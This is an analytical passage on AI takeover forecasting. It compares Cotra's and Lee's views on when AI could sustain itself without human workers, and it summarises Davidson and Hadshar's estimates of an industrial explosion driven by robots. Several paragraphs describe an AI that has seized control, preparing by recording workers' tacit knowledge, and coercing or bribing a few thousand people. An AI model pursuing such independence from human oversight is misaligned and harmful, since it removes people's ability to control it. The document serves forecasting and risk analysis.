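The arithmetic supports Lee on this point. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. If the true number is 50 million, automating 99% of their work would still leave enough work for 500,000 people. Reducing that to 5,000 would require automating 99.99%, and self-sufficiency would require automating all of it. Lee points out that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining improvement would take.

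Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will learn the remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, code and answer history questions together. This is possible, but it has happened only with tasks done on a computer.

#### Tacit knowledge

Some of what workers know is not written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained, because thousands of people know things such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong.

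Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make a factory much more profitable, though he agrees that building more factories would be profitable.

His example also has everyone disappear without warning. An AI that had already taken control could choose when to stop relying on chip workers, and it could record what they did for years beforehand. The need for workers' tacit knowledge would probably delay an AI's independence, but it would be a smaller obstacle for an AI that had time to prepare than for one that suddenly lost its workers to a plague.

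#### People with earpieces

Both expect a weaker milestone to come earlier. People without the relevant expertise could do skilled physical work by wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI told them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra suggests a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, and hopes that people would refuse.

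The number of people AI depends on may matter more than the date when it becomes fully self-sufficient. Nobody could secretly coerce 10 million people, but a few thousand could be coerced or bribed, or might join willingly. Cotra wants researchers to work out the current number and track it as it falls.

#### What would change their minds

Lee would shorten his forecast if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and much more common. Cotra would lengthen hers if general-purpose robotics stalled, or if robots did not take over more of the work in producing chips and power. The recent growth in humanoid production slightly supports Cotra's forecast, but it isn't evidence that the robots are getting easier to repair.

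Cotra also sees a route that does not depend on humanoids, in which a superintelligent AI directs people and robots to develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee agrees that a clever enough AI would probably find some route, but thinks it could take decades. This disagreement may account for much of the gap between their forecasts, and there is very little evidence on either side.

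### The industrial explosion

How soon an AI could do without people also depends on how fast robots multiply once they can build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note, calls this feedback loop an "industrial explosion" and divides it into three stages.

In the first, AI directs human workers, as in the earpiece scenario but with ordinary paid jobs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could make workers about 2 times as productive, better management could make firms about 3 times as productive, and people leaving office jobs that AI had taken over could double the number of manual workers:

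2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to a 10-fold increase in physical output

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more robots and factories. In the third, the machines become very small, because smaller ones are quicker to build.

#### How fast robots could double

The world's stock of robots most recently took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's hardware but unlimited AI to run it.

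One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The other method asks how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work:

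$100,000 to build ÷ $240,000 a year = about 5 months

Building new factories quickly would raise this to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human office work could bring it back to about one year.

These calculations assume that robots can already do every physical task as well as a person, which is the hardest problem to solve. Even with that assumption, the note's estimates for the first doubling differ somewhat, from around a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

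The number of robots should double faster as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. The table shows how long it would take to go from 100,000 capable humanoids to 100 million, which is about ten doublings. The last column assumes that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots.

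| First doubling takes | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 6 years, as recently | 60 years | 32 years |

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. That is within the table's range, so he and the optimists may disagree more about when the first good prototype will exist than about how fast robots could multiply.

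#### The upper limit

Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks. They point out that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so nature already has machines with brains that copy themselves this quickly.

The analogy shows that physics allows such speeds, but it is a poor guide to what industry could achieve. A fruit fly grows from rotting fruit and does not need a chip factory, a copper mine or a power station. The note includes the caveat that one necessary kind of equipment could hold back all the others if it were slow to improve.

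#### Who would build the robots

An industrial explosion could begin without an AI plot. Cheap physical labour could end hunger and make almost everyone richer, and governments would want the military advantages. People would therefore probably build most of the robots themselves, as Karnofsky also expects, and the robots would already be in place if an AI later turned against them.

If the doubling time were six years, governments would have decades to notice that AI no longer depended much on people and to decide what to do about it. If it were one year, they might have less than a decade. Coefficient Giving's note discusses whether people could deliberately keep AI reliant on them, for example by reserving some steps in making chips or running power stations for human workers. That would slow growth, so a country that did it alone could fall behind one that automated everything.
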